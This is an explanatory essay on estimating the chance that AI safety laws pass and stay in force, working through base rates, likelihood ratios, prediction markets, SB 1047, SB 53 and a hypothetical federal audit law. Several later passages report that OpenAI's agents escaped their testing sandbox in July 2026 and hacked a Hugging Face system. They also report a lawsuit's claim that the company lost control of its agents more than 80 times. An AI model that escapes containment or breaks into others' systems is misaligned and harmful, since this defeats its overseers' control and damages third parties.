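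The second result makes the model look better at forecasting than it is. For 87% of the bills, the newest text was still the original, because the bills went no further. A revised version usually exists because a committee or a chamber has acted, so its wording and length could indicate that the bill had already advanced, which anyone following the bill would know anyway. For a bill that a member has just introduced, the relevant scores are 0.85 and 0.029.

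Those scores still show skill at ranking bills. At introduction, most of that skill came from context, and text alone did no better than the base rate on the Brier score. A sponsor in the majority party was a particularly strong sign of success. An AI bill's sponsors may therefore be a better guide to whether it will pass than the details of its compute threshold, at least until the bill starts to advance through the legislature.

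Eidelman and colleagues built similar models for all 50 states and Washington, D.C., using about a million bills. They predicted whether a bill would reach the floor, an easier target than enactment. Their inputs were the sponsors, the committees, basic facts about the bill, its official title and description, and a score for each legislator's past success in moving bills through the process. With all these inputs, the model was right 86% of the time on average, compared with 68% for always guessing the more common outcome in that state, and its AUC was 0.85. Adding votes, amendments and other events after introduction raised accuracy to 94%, for much the same reason that newer texts helped Nay's model.

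The state study's test was less strict than Nay's. It used ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and predicts each part from the other nine. A model tested this way can learn from bills introduced after the ones it is predicting, so it may score below 86% on next year's session.

The Kenyan study shows why accuracy is a poor guide when success is rare. Its best model was right 81% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.15. If the test bills resembled the full set, predicting failure for every bill would have been right about 86% of the time, and giving every bill the 14% base rate would have had a Brier score of about 0.12. The likely cause is a training step that added artificial examples of successful bills, which can help a model recognize successes but also makes success look more common than it is.

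All three studies predate ChatGPT. Today's language models can process a whole bill and the news about it, but testing them on old bills is difficult because the outcomes may be in their training data. A fair test would use bills that passed or died after the training data ended. It would also need to compare the forecasts with the base rate on a measure such as the Brier score, because a model that predicted failure for every bill in the 118th Congress would have been right 98% of the time.

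### Policies that pass inside other bills

The base rates above are for named bills, but Congress often enacts a policy through a vehicle, a larger or unrelated bill that carries it into law. The Affordable Care Act, for example, became law as H.R. 3590, which began as a short bill about housing taxes for members of the military. Nay's model gave H.R. 3590 a 23% chance of becoming law based on its original text and 60% based on the newest version, by then a 906-page health care law, so the first forecast was about a different policy. Similarly, the 21st Century Cures Act passed in a bill that was originally about tsunami warnings.

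A count of bills records each of these as a success for the vehicle and a failure for any separate bill with the same content, so the rate for named bills understates a policy's chance of passing. Nay notes that this is especially common with tax bills. In AI, for example, Steptoe lists the SAFE BOTs Act, on chatbots used by minors, only as "introduced", although the House has passed a package that contains it.

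Bundling also makes the decline in Congress's output look steeper than it is. The 117th Congress enacted 365 laws, according to Washington State University's *Congress has been historically unproductive. How did we get here?*, which is below the long-run average. But Roll Call's *Lawmaking lows?* (2024) points out that it was the most productive Congress since at least 1947 by number of pages, partly because of large pandemic spending bills. Bundling does not explain the whole decline, however. The Fulcrum found that Trump had signed 1,976 pages of legislation in his second term, fewer than he or Biden had signed by the same point in their previous terms.

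Negotiators can also remove a policy from the larger bill it is attached to, even when that bill is almost certain to pass, as the annual defense bill is. In December 2024, congressional leaders added unrelated legislation to a stopgap spending bill, which ran to nearly 1,550 pages. The deal collapsed, and Congress passed a much shorter bill without most of the additions.

A policy can pass as its own bill or as part of another bill, and a forecaster can estimate the chance of each separately. If those chances are *a* and *b*, and the two routes are independent, the policy's overall chance of passing is 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). For example, if *a* is 2% and *b* is 3%, the overall chance is just under 5%.

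Assuming that bills pass or fail independently can produce large errors when many of them propose the same thing. Nay found 296 bills that named the Affordable Care Act in their titles and tried to amend or repeal it, and none became law. If each had had an independent 4% chance, about 12 should have passed, and the probability of none passing would have been less than 1 in 100,000. The bills all failed because they faced the same obstacles. The chances of ten AI audit bills would likewise be far from independent.

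### Converting a rate to another period

Bills die when a Congress ends, so the natural unit for a federal base rate is two years. If a policy has probability *p* of passing in each Congress, and supporters reintroduce it every time, its chance over *n* Congresses is:

**1 − (1 − *p*)^*n***

At 4% per Congress, the formula gives a 7.8% chance of passage over two Congresses and 11.5% over three. It assumes that the outcome in each Congress is independent of the others. But a policy that has failed twice may face the same opponents the third time, so the true figure will often be lower, though it could be higher if support is growing.

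The simplest way to estimate a bill's chance of passing in part of a Congress is to assume the chance is the same each year. A 4% chance over two years then becomes 1 − √0.96, or 2.0%, for one year. But Congress doesn't pass laws at an even pace. The National Archives' *118th Congress* lists 34 laws from the first session, and its page for the second session lists 240. If a bill's chances had followed that pattern, 4% over the Congress would have meant about 0.5% in the first year and 3.5% in the second. The 119th has been more even so far, so a forecaster should average several Congresses before relying on a split this extreme.

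A December 31 deadline also excludes a few laws, because President Biden signed several bills from the 118th Congress in the first week of January 2025.

### The starting point for the audit law

The starting probability for the invented audit law is 4%. If the question opens in December 2026, the period up to the end of 2028 covers the last weeks of one Congress and all but the last few days of the next. That is close enough to a single Congress that forecasters can use the per-Congress rate without adjusting it.

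The choice between 4% and the more recent 1.7% is less clear. For one named bill, 1.7% would be the better starting point. But the audit question accepts any bill, including a larger one that contains the rule as a provision, which justifies a higher figure. Using 4% assumes a chance of about 2.3% that the rule passes in some other bill, which is plausible, though no count of past cases establishes it. The longer-run rate of 4% is therefore a convenient round figure for a policy and, like the example's other numbers, is illustrative.

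The 12% rate for state AI bills is not a good alternative. States pass a much larger share of their bills than Congress does, and most state AI laws require less than an audit before release. Starting at 12% would triple the estimate only because the bills are about the same subject.

A 4% chance of passage means odds of 1 to 24, which is the probability that the bill passes divided by the probability that it doesn't. These odds don't yet account for who supports the bill, who opposes it, or what the president would do.

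## Adjusting for the politics of the bill and for market prices

Bills with well-placed sponsors pass more often than average, and bills the president dislikes pass less often. To turn such facts into numbers, a forecaster asks how much likelier each one would be if the bill were going to pass than if it were going to fail. This number is the likelihood ratio, and it multiplies the odds:

**new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the bill passes ÷ chance of the evidence if it fails)**

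Counting cases shows why this works. Suppose there are 1,000 proposals like the invented audit law, and 40 pass and 960 fail, matching the 4% starting point. Suppose also that 60% of the successes, but only 15% of the failures, have both a majority-party sponsor on the right committee and some interest from the party's leaders. Then 24 successes and 144 failures have both, so 24 of these 168 proposals pass, or 14%. The formula gives the same answer. The ratio is 60 ÷ 15, or 4, and multiplying it by the starting odds of 40 ÷ 960, or 0.042, gives new odds of 0.167. Dividing the new odds by one plus the new odds gives a probability of 14%.

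Two more adjustments complete the estimate for the audit law. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Evidence | Multiply by | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 0.042 | 4% |
| Majority sponsor on the committee, with leadership interest | 4 | 0.167 | 14% |
| Several possible vehicles | 1.5 | 0.25 | 20% |
| Reluctant president | 0.5 | 0.125 | 11% |

Multiplying the probability directly by the ratio would give 12%, which is close, but this shortcut fails for bills that are more likely to pass. For a bill with a 40% chance and a ratio of 4, it gives an impossible 160%, while multiplying the odds gives 73%.

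A fact that is true of nearly every law may be weak evidence that a bill will pass, because all that matters is how many times more common the fact is among bills that pass than among bills that fail. If 90% of successful bills have a cosponsor from the other party but 75% of failed ones do too, finding such a cosponsor should raise the odds of passage by only a fifth.

### Counting the same evidence twice

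Each ratio has to allow for the evidence already used. Suppose the forecaster has already counted a majority sponsor with interested leaders, then learns that the committee's chair supports the audit law. Such a sponsor usually has the chair's support anyway, so the forecaster should look only at bills with such a sponsor and ask how much more common the chair's support is among those that pass than among those that fail. If it is 1.2 times as common, the probability rises from 11% to 13%. On its own, the chair's support might have a ratio of 4, but using that figure here would raise the odds from 0.125 to 0.5 and the probability to 33%.

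The base rate can cause the same mistake. The 4% already reflects the chance of passing inside another bill, so the 1.5 for vehicles is justified only if the audit law has better chances of this than the average policy. Some of the bills behind the 4% failed because a president opposed them, so the 0.5 should reflect only how much more reluctant this president is than the average president.

The example may also need an adjustment for opposition to the bill. The 4% comes from all bills, including many minor ones that nobody opposes, and a law that lets an auditor block a rich company's product is harder to pass than most. A forecaster who multiplied by a further 0.5 to account for this would get 6%.

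### Federal proposals in late 2026

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would require frontier developers with revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would also require audits twice a year.

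The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but noted that industry, civil society and labor groups opposed it. Much of the opposition was to preemption, which would override state laws on AI development for three years. Before the draft came out, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI safety advocacy group, had begun running advertisements in Trahan's home state urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

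In July the two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as drawn from the larger draft. It had five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill kept preemption, which may be what a federal audit rule has to offer companies and Republicans in return for their support. But preemption also loses the votes of people who would otherwise support the bill. Forecasters who count bipartisan sponsorship in a bill's favor should therefore also account for opposition to the terms that made that sponsorship possible.

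The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is much stricter than the audit law. According to the magazine Reason, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. The bill expires when the 119th Congress ends in early January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. A new version might start at 1.7%, the recent rate for a named bill. Doubling the odds because Casar will be in the majority, and multiplying by 0.2 for a near-certain veto, gives 0.7%. These factors are rough judgments, but no plausible values would bring the ban's chance of passing close to the audit law's. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

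### Committees and the floor

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, gaining at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House seats, as Franzen (2026) reports in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*. From January, their leaders will decide which bills get a hearing and a vote.

The summer of 2026 showed how much the second of these decisions matters. Committees approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The House passed a bill on the energy costs of data centers that same week. That month, the Senate blocked a bill that would have required developers to build in an emergency shutdown, even though its sponsor, John Kennedy of Louisiana, belonged to the Republican majority, according to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take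 Congress* (Giella, 2026).

The evidence on the new leaders is mixed. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report, says that Trahan plans to push a bill requiring independent experts to evaluate leading models against safety standards. Trahan is therefore close to the sponsor in the worked example. But when Chuck Schumer, the expected Senate majority leader, discussed his priorities two days after the election, the only one reported was protecting consumers from the energy costs of data centers. A forecaster who decided that the audit law had a good sponsor but little interest from the leadership might use 2 instead of 4, which would lower the final estimate from 11% to 6%.

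Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. The Democrats' gains leave them well short of that, so the audit law would need Republican votes even if every Democrat supported it.

A committee vote would be much stronger evidence than a good sponsor. In the 118th Congress, 1.7% of all bills became law, compared with about 20% of those that a committee reported, so the odds were about 14 times higher for reported bills than for all bills. If a committee reported the audit law, the forecaster should replace the sponsor multiplier of 4 with a larger number instead of multiplying by both, because well-placed sponsors are one reason committees act.

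### The president and the voluntary accord

Donald Trump will be president throughout the period the audit question covers. Claims Journal says he has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules and that any such legislation would face "steep odds" while he is in office. Before the midterms, he said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

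The factor of 0.5 is milder than this record might suggest. It reduces the probability from 20% to 11%, so a little over half of the laws that would otherwise have passed still do. They would most plausibly pass as part of a larger bill, because vetoing a large bill over one provision is politically difficult. The only veto Congress overrode in Trump's first term was of a defense bill.

Must-pass bills can include almost any measure. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a water projects act, a forestry act and an authorization for the State Department. Two more annual defense bills are due before the end of 2028, along with the bills that fund the government. But a forecaster who thinks that Trump's allies in Congress would keep an audit rule out of those bills should use a lower factor. This choice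 affects the final estimate more than any other judgment in the example. The estimate is 5% with a factor of 0.2 and 20% with no adjustment for the president.

Trump has accepted outside scrutiny of AI when it is voluntary. On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Franzen writes that the accord relies on company-run safeguards, external audits and board oversight, and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began the discussions and circulated some of the language. Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

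The accord could raise or lower the audit law's chances. It gives Congress a reason to wait and the president a reason to say that a law is unnecessary. But it also gets companies used to audits, and those that pay for them may want a law that binds their competitors. The closest precedent is the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the Biden White House in 2023, which no comparable federal law followed. One case isn't enough to estimate how much an accord changes the odds, so a forecaster could reasonably leave them unchanged.

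### Money and public opinion

Companies rarely spend heavily to stop a bill that has no chance, so the bills they fight may pass more often than the average bill, even if the spending makes each one less likely to pass. To estimate the effect of that spending, a forecaster should compare bills that faced a big industry campaign with bills that didn't but were at the same stage and had similar support.

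Some of the political spending also risks being counted twice. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, personally gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections) aligned with Trump. The gift may help explain why the White House prefers voluntary rules, but the factor for a reluctant president already covers that preference. Leading the Future, the $100 million industry fund that opposed the RAISE Act's co-author, targets legislators, so its spending provides more new evidence.

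In a Reuters poll published in October 2026, most voters thought that the administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough, and wanted new rules. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, reported that 81% of voters in its own pre-election poll wanted candidates who support AI safety. These results justify a ratio only slightly above 1, because many popular policies never pass, and a voter who wants "AI safety" may have no view on audits or may care more about chatbots and children. A legislator losing a seat over AI would be stronger evidence, because other legislators would notice.

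### The calendar and warning shots

As the deadline approaches, the absence of a law is evidence that none will pass in time. If a law that was going to pass by the end of 2028 was equally likely to pass in 2027 or 2028, then seeing none by the end of 2027 has a likelihood ratio of 0.5, and the estimate for the audit law falls from 11% to 6%. If Congress instead passes 88% of its laws in the second year, as the 118th Congress did, the estimate falls only to 10%. A forecaster who writes down the expected timetable at the start will know how much to lower the estimate after a year without a law.

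A warning shot is a harm caused by AI that falls short of catastrophe but alarms the public or the government. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped their testing environment and broke into a system at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two House members, one from each party, then worked on the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to suspend their most powerful systems. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam called for a committee vote on the FRONTIER Act in September, with new language on containing AI systems.

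Five months later, none of this had produced a law. The incident is good evidence that a moderate warning shot leads to new bills and some committee work, but weaker evidence about what a more severe one would lead to. Ed Mills, an analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition.

A forecaster should estimate the bill's chances with and without a crisis, then weight each estimate by the probability of that scenario. Suppose another bill has a 5% chance of passing normally and a 30% chance after a severe warning shot. If the chance of such an event in time is 20%, the bill's overall chance is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%. The crisis scenario contributes 6 of those 10 percentage points. If a crisis happens, the forecaster should move to 30% and not raise the estimate further for public alarm or new cosponsors,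 because the 30% estimate already includes their effects.

### The forecasts of SB 1047

California's SB 1047 is a clear example of how forecasts of an AI bill change. After the legislature passed it in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom had until September 30 to sign or veto it, and it would have become law if he had done neither.

In an online discussion at the time, one participant asked why others thought a veto about 50% likely when the base rate was about 15%. Replies included estimates of 60% and 80%. Polymarket traders at one point put the chance of enactment at 57%. Ten days before the deadline, traders in *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?*, a play-money market on Manifold, put the chance of a signature at 17%, a veto at 77% and the bill becoming law unsigned at 6%. The chance of enactment was therefore 23%, six points above the figure for a signature alone. Newsom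 vetoed the bill on September 29.

| Forecast | Chance of enactment | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Veto rate of 15% alone | 85% | 0.72 |
| Polymarket | 57% | 0.32 |
| Manifold, ten days before the deadline | 23% | 0.05 |
| Metaculus, at close | 1% | 0.0001 |

The last row doesn't show foresight, because Metaculus' *Will California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) closed on September 30, the day after the veto. A second Manifold market, which copied the Metaculus question, also stood at 23% ten days before the deadline. The match is only weak confirmation, since traders on the same site could see both prices.

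Moving from 85% to 23% means dividing the odds of enactment by 19, so forecasters needed strong evidence, some of which was public. Most bills that reach a California governor are routine, but this one had split the state's Democrats. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the U.S. House, had publicly opposed it, which was very unusual for a state bill by a member of her own party. AI companies and investors had lobbied hard for a veto. Newsom was also widely thought to want to run for president, so he had more reason than a state legislator to care about national party leaders and donors.

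These facts overlap, because Newsom's ambition is part of the reason Pelosi's view and the industry's mattered to him. A cautious forecaster might have treated them as a single piece of evidence with a ratio of 0.3, which lowers 85% to 63%. The best evidence came in mid-September, when Newsom publicly worried about the bill's "chilling effect". Governors rarely criticize bills they are about to sign. A ratio of 0.2 for that remark lowers 63% to 25%, close to the markets' figure. Such ratios are easy to choose once the outcome is known, so this calculation shows only that a forecaster using reasonable values could have reached 25% beforehand.

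Newsom's stated reason, that the bill covered only the largest models, would have been harder to predict. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, argued that this couldn't be the real reason, because a broader bill would have been even more likely to draw a veto. He suggested that Newsom was worried about the industry, had given in to lobbying, or was thinking of his presidential ambitions. His doubt about the stated reason is supported by the fact that Newsom signed SB 53 a year later, although it is also limited to the largest models. SB 53 differed from the vetoed bill mostly in how much it demanded of developers. Forecasters can learn more from the duties in a bill and who opposes them than from the objections in a veto message.

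Newsom also signed more than a dozen other AI bills that month. The net effect of these signings on the odds for SB 1047 was unclear. They may have shown that he was willing to regulate AI, but they also allowed him to veto SB 1047, the most contested bill, without appearing to ignore the subject.

### How far to trust a market price

Market prices and crowd forecasts can reflect information that a single analyst would miss, such as what legislative staff are hearing. But there is little evidence of how accurate these forecasts are for AI laws. SB 1047 failed, and no law met the terms of the 2025 Metaculus and RAND questions about federal AI regulation. A forecaster who always answered 1% would have scored very well on all three, but very badly on SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which both became law.

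Measuring a market's accuracy takes many resolved questions. If 20 unrelated bills each had a market price of 20%, the share that passed would have a standard error of about nine points, so the results could not reliably distinguish an accurate market from one whose prices were ten points too high. Bills on the same subject before the same Congress are related, which makes the results even less reliable.

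Thin trading makes a price less reliable. Polymarket's contract on SB 1047 attracted 519 traders and about $554,000 in volume, which is small for a market that many people quoted. A few large positions can move the price in a market that small, and the traders holding them may have motives other than accuracy. One of the largest holders of "No" in a market on the bill described the position as mostly an emotional hedge, because winning money would soften the disappointment of a veto. This person thought a veto was likely but would have bet much less without that motive.

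A long wait for payment also distorts prices, especially for unlikely events. Suppose that in December 2026, a market on whether a law will be enacted by the end of 2028 sells "Yes" contracts for 11 cents and "No" contracts for about 89 cents, with each winning contract paid $1. A trader who believes the chance is 5% expects to get back 95 cents from each "No" contract, a gain of 6.7% over two years. Safe bonds paying 4% a year would earn 8.2%, so the trader has no reason to bet, even though the "Yes" price is more than double their estimate. At that interest rate, buying "No" is worthwhile only for people who put the chance below about 4%, and buying "Yes" only for those who put it above about 12%. The price could stay at 11 cents while everyone's estimate was anywhere between those two figures.

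The distortion shrinks as the deadline approaches. In June, with seven months left on the 2026 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts, it is about two percentage points. Polymarket kept its SB 1047 contract open after Newsom's veto in case the legislature overrode him, and traders were still buying "No" at 99.8 and 99.9 cents. They accepted a profit of a fifth of a cent or less because their money would be tied up for only a day or so. Some exchanges also pay interest on money in open positions, which reduces the distortion further.

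Share prices are even harder to convert into a probability. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) puts the fall in technology stocks after the midterms at $2.5 trillion. Investors feared that the new Congress would slow AI development, but they also doubted that the industry's huge spending would pay off. The size of the fall doesn't show how much each concern contributed.

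### Combining a price with an estimate

Before using a contract's price, a forecaster should check that the contract covers the event being forecast. If the contract is broader and has the same deadline, its price is a rough upper limit on the bill's chance of passing. For example, if there is a 9% chance that any law restricting AI passes by a certain date, an audit law that would count as one has at most a 9% chance of passing by then. If the contract covers a different event, as Kalshi's 2026 contract does when the forecast is about audits, its price is only indirect evidence about Congress.

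When the events match, one way to combine the two numbers is to take a weighted average on the odds scale:

**combined odds = (own odds)^(1 − *w*) × (market odds)^*w***

Here *w* is the weight on the market, from 0 to 1. Suppose an analyst's estimate for a real bill is 11% and a market price, corrected for the time the money is tied up, is 20%. The odds are 0.125 and 0.25. With equal weights, the combined odds are 0.177, which is a probability of 15%. If the market is thinly traded and the analyst gives it a weight of a quarter, the result is 13%. No formula sets the weight, but it should be more than half for a busy market with a near deadline and clear criteria, and much less for a play-money market with a handful of traders.

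Forecasters can instead start from the market price and adjust it only for information that traders don't have. This avoids counting the president's position twice if the price already reflects it. It also limits the effect of news that traders expected. Suppose traders thought that Democrats had a 70% chance of winning Congress, and gave a bill a 12% chance of passing if they won and 4% if they lost. The price before the election would be 0.7 × 12% + 0.3 × 4% = 9.6%. A Democratic victory should then raise it only to 12%, even though the bill is three times as likely to pass after a win as after a loss.

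Experts' remarks are harder to combine because they often contain no number. Mills also told Reuters that "the probability of legislation is much higher than people anticipate". That could mean 15% or 60%, and the legislation could cover anything from electricity bills to audits.

No market trades on the invented audit law, so its estimate stays at 11%.

### AI forecasters

Language models can now produce forecasts of this kind in minutes. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck 2026) compares their accuracy with people's using ForecastBench, an ongoing test that scores forecasts of real events. By June 2026 the best models had improved significantly since 2024 and were about as accurate as the median public participant, but still less accurate than superforecasters.

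The comparison with people is indirect because humans answered only the July 2024 questions. To put the 2024 human scores and the 2025–26 model scores on one scale, Abaluck used two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. Each had been tested throughout one of the two periods, and both had answered the same questions in six rounds in 2025, where GPT-4.1's Brier score was consistently better by 0.015. Abaluck also chose the "best" model in each round from its earlier results, because choosing it afterward would have favored models that had guessed luckily.

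Developers have released stronger models since then, so the gap with superforecasters may have narrowed or closed. The results also combine many subjects, so they don't show how well models predict legislation. A model may have detailed information about a bill's text and history but no access to the private conversations in which party leaders decide which bills reach the floor.

Models are useful even if they don't match the best human forecasters. They can forecast questions that have no market, or one with too little trading to be reliable, and can update every estimate whenever a committee acts. Abaluck recommends giving them prediction market prices as an input. That should improve their forecasts, but an analyst who then averages the model's forecast with the same market price counts the price twice. To get a more independent forecast, the analyst can withhold market prices from the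 model and block it from looking them up.

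## From a signed bill to a rule in force

The 11% estimate for the audit law is only the chance that it passes. The expected reduction in risk also depends on *f*, the chance that the law, if it passes, is in force as written.

The wording of the passage question determines what *f* should include. If Congress weakened the audit before voting, the question about the audit law would resolve to No, so the 11% already reflects that possibility. A question about a named bill would still resolve to Yes, so the forecaster would have to discount for the weaker audit in *f*.

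### Dilution

California's SB 53 kept much less of SB 1047 than readers might expect from the bills' similar subjects, and New York's RAISE Act lost many of the same provisions. The table combines comparisons from the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, original | RAISE Act, amended |
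|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Yearly | None | Yearly | None |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Usual time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine, first violation | 10% of compute cost | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, later violations | 30% of compute cost | $1 million | $30 million | $3 million |

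SB 1047 applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so its maximum fine for a first violation would have been at least ten times SB 53's cap. SB 53 also had an audit requirement until legislators removed it shortly before passage, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*.

New York weakened its law after Governor Kathy Hochul signed it. She had opened negotiations with a text almost identical to SB 53, as City & State New York (2025) reported, but the version she signed in December 2025 still required audits. New York removed that requirement three months later, but a question about whether the state would enact an audit requirement in 2025 would still have resolved to Yes. The audit law's criteria also ignore later amendments, so *f* has to allow for this kind of reversal.

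Some changes weakened the RAISE Act, but others strengthened it. Cooley notes that the amendments added a 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They also gave a new office in the state's financial regulator the power to write rules. A forecaster should compare the final duties one by one, because the law's effect may depend mostly on a single provision.

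Illinois is now the only state whose AI law requires an outside audit, according to DLA Piper (2026). Governors have signed two such requirements, and one has survived. Two cases are too few for a base rate, and New York's reversal followed a state custom that has no close federal equivalent. A president who disliked part of the audit law would need Congress to pass a second bill.

### Preemption and the courts

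On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The order could not repeal them, so it directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in federal court. State of AI's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* calls this preemption by lawsuit. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that the Commerce Department must first identify a state law and refer it to the task force. The Justice Department then has to sue and persuade a judge to block the law. If referral, lawsuit and injunction each had a 60% chance once the previous step had happened, a state law would have about a 22% chance of being blocked.

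Forecasters on Good Judgment Open thought California's law was in more danger than that. The site asked whether a court would block or invalidate any part of SB 53 before October 10, 2026. Early in the year the crowd gave this a 72.4% chance, up 13 points in a month. But California was still implementing the law in November, when Ziosi and colleagues published their advice on how to do it, so no court had stopped the law as a whole. This suggests the answer was No, though a ruling against one provision or a brief restraining order would have been enough for a Yes. If it was No, the squared error of the 72.4% forecast was 0.52, about twice that of a 50% forecast.

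Even a Yes might have left most of SB 53 in place, so it would have been a mistake to use 72% as the chance that the law would lose its force. The value of *f* depends on whether a court would block the provisions that reduce risk.

A law can also go partly unenforced before a court rules on it. In April 2026, Elon Musk's xAI sued to block Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems. The Justice Department moved to join the suit, arguing that the law violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes this as apparently the first federal attempt to strike down a state AI law since the order. Colorado's attorney general then agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on the company's request for an injunction, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit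 Challenging Colorado AI Act*. In California, however, a federal judge refused xAI's request to block a law on disclosing training data. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* covers the appeal.

The task force does not threaten the hypothetical audit law, which is federal, but developers could still challenge the law on constitutional grounds. They might argue that holding back a model until an auditor approves it restricts speech in advance, or that Congress gave private auditors too much government power. A court could uphold the audit but strike down the hold on release, the part of the law most likely to stop a dangerous model.

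The obstacles that make the audit law unlikely to pass, such as the need for 60 votes in the Senate, would also make it hard to repeal. The example uses an 80% chance that the law survives both court challenges and repeal, which is roughly what a 10% chance of losing it to each would give.

### Delay

The EU postponed part of its AI Act without repealing it. The duties for a first group of "high-risk" systems, including those that screen job applicants, were due to start in August 2026, and those for a second group in August 2027. An amendment that came into force on July 27, 2026, less than a week before the first deadline, moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review. The duties for the most capable general-purpose models had already begun in August 2025, so a forecaster interested in frontier models should not treat the whole Act as delayed.

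A delay matters because the rule cannot prevent a catastrophe that happens before it takes effect. If the risk is spread evenly over a ten-year forecast and the rule was due to apply throughout, starting 16 months late would remove 13% of its effect. The loss would be greater if most of the danger came early, as it might if AI continues to improve quickly.

Illinois's law delays the start of audits, which Levi and colleagues note gives developers time to set up compliance programs. A scheduled delay is part of the law "as written", so it should reduce the estimated effect and leave *f* unchanged. Forecasters can account for an unscheduled postponement in either the effect or *f*, but should count it only once. The simplest approach is to count the rule as not in force if the postponement lasts beyond the date of the risk forecast, and to reduce the effect if it is shorter.

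### Enforcement and funding

SB 53 had its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. A state official told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under the law, according to Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The public learned what had happened from the companies.

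This gap was in the law's text, so better enforcement would not have closed it. The following month, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The audit law would have the same gap, because it requires an audit before release and a model could escape during testing, before the audit was due.

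Companies' compliance with the duties that SB 53 does impose is also in doubt. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. When California's attorney general later sued OpenAI over the hack, the title page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cited general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas with mostly public information and a few dozen redacted messages. If an attorney general with subpoena powers struggles to get such records, a new audit office could too.

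An audit can satisfy a law without revealing much. After the hack, OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. Mission Local reports that the company limited them to an 18-day period, although it had detected irregular activity weeks earlier. The researchers also agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards had been. OpenAI could set these limits because the investigation was voluntary. According to DLA Piper, the Illinois law requires that auditors have access to all the material they need. The invented law requires the auditor to examine the model itself, but an agency would have to decide how much access the auditor gets.

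Enforcement depends partly on how the regulator is funded and how large the fines are. New York will charge large developers a fee to help pay for its new office, which protects the office somewhat from budget cuts. A federal regulator without such a fee would depend on Congress for funds each year. A fine deters a developer only if it costs more than delaying a release would. A company that expected to earn $10 million from releasing a model a month early might release it and pay a $1 million penalty.

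If the audit law passed, it would probably be late in Trump's term, so the next president, who takes office in January 2029, would do most of the enforcing. Nobody knows who that will be or how they will view the law. The example therefore uses a 50% chance that, if the law survives, the government enforces it in substance, meaning that auditors get real access, a bad result delays a release, and penalties are high enough to deter violations. Like the 80%, this figure is illustrative.

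If a law that passes has an 80% chance of surviving in court, and a law that survives has a 50% chance of being in force as written, then the chance that a law that passes is in force as written is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. The 50% already assumes that the law survives, so a forecaster who lowered it to allow for hostile judges should raise it again.

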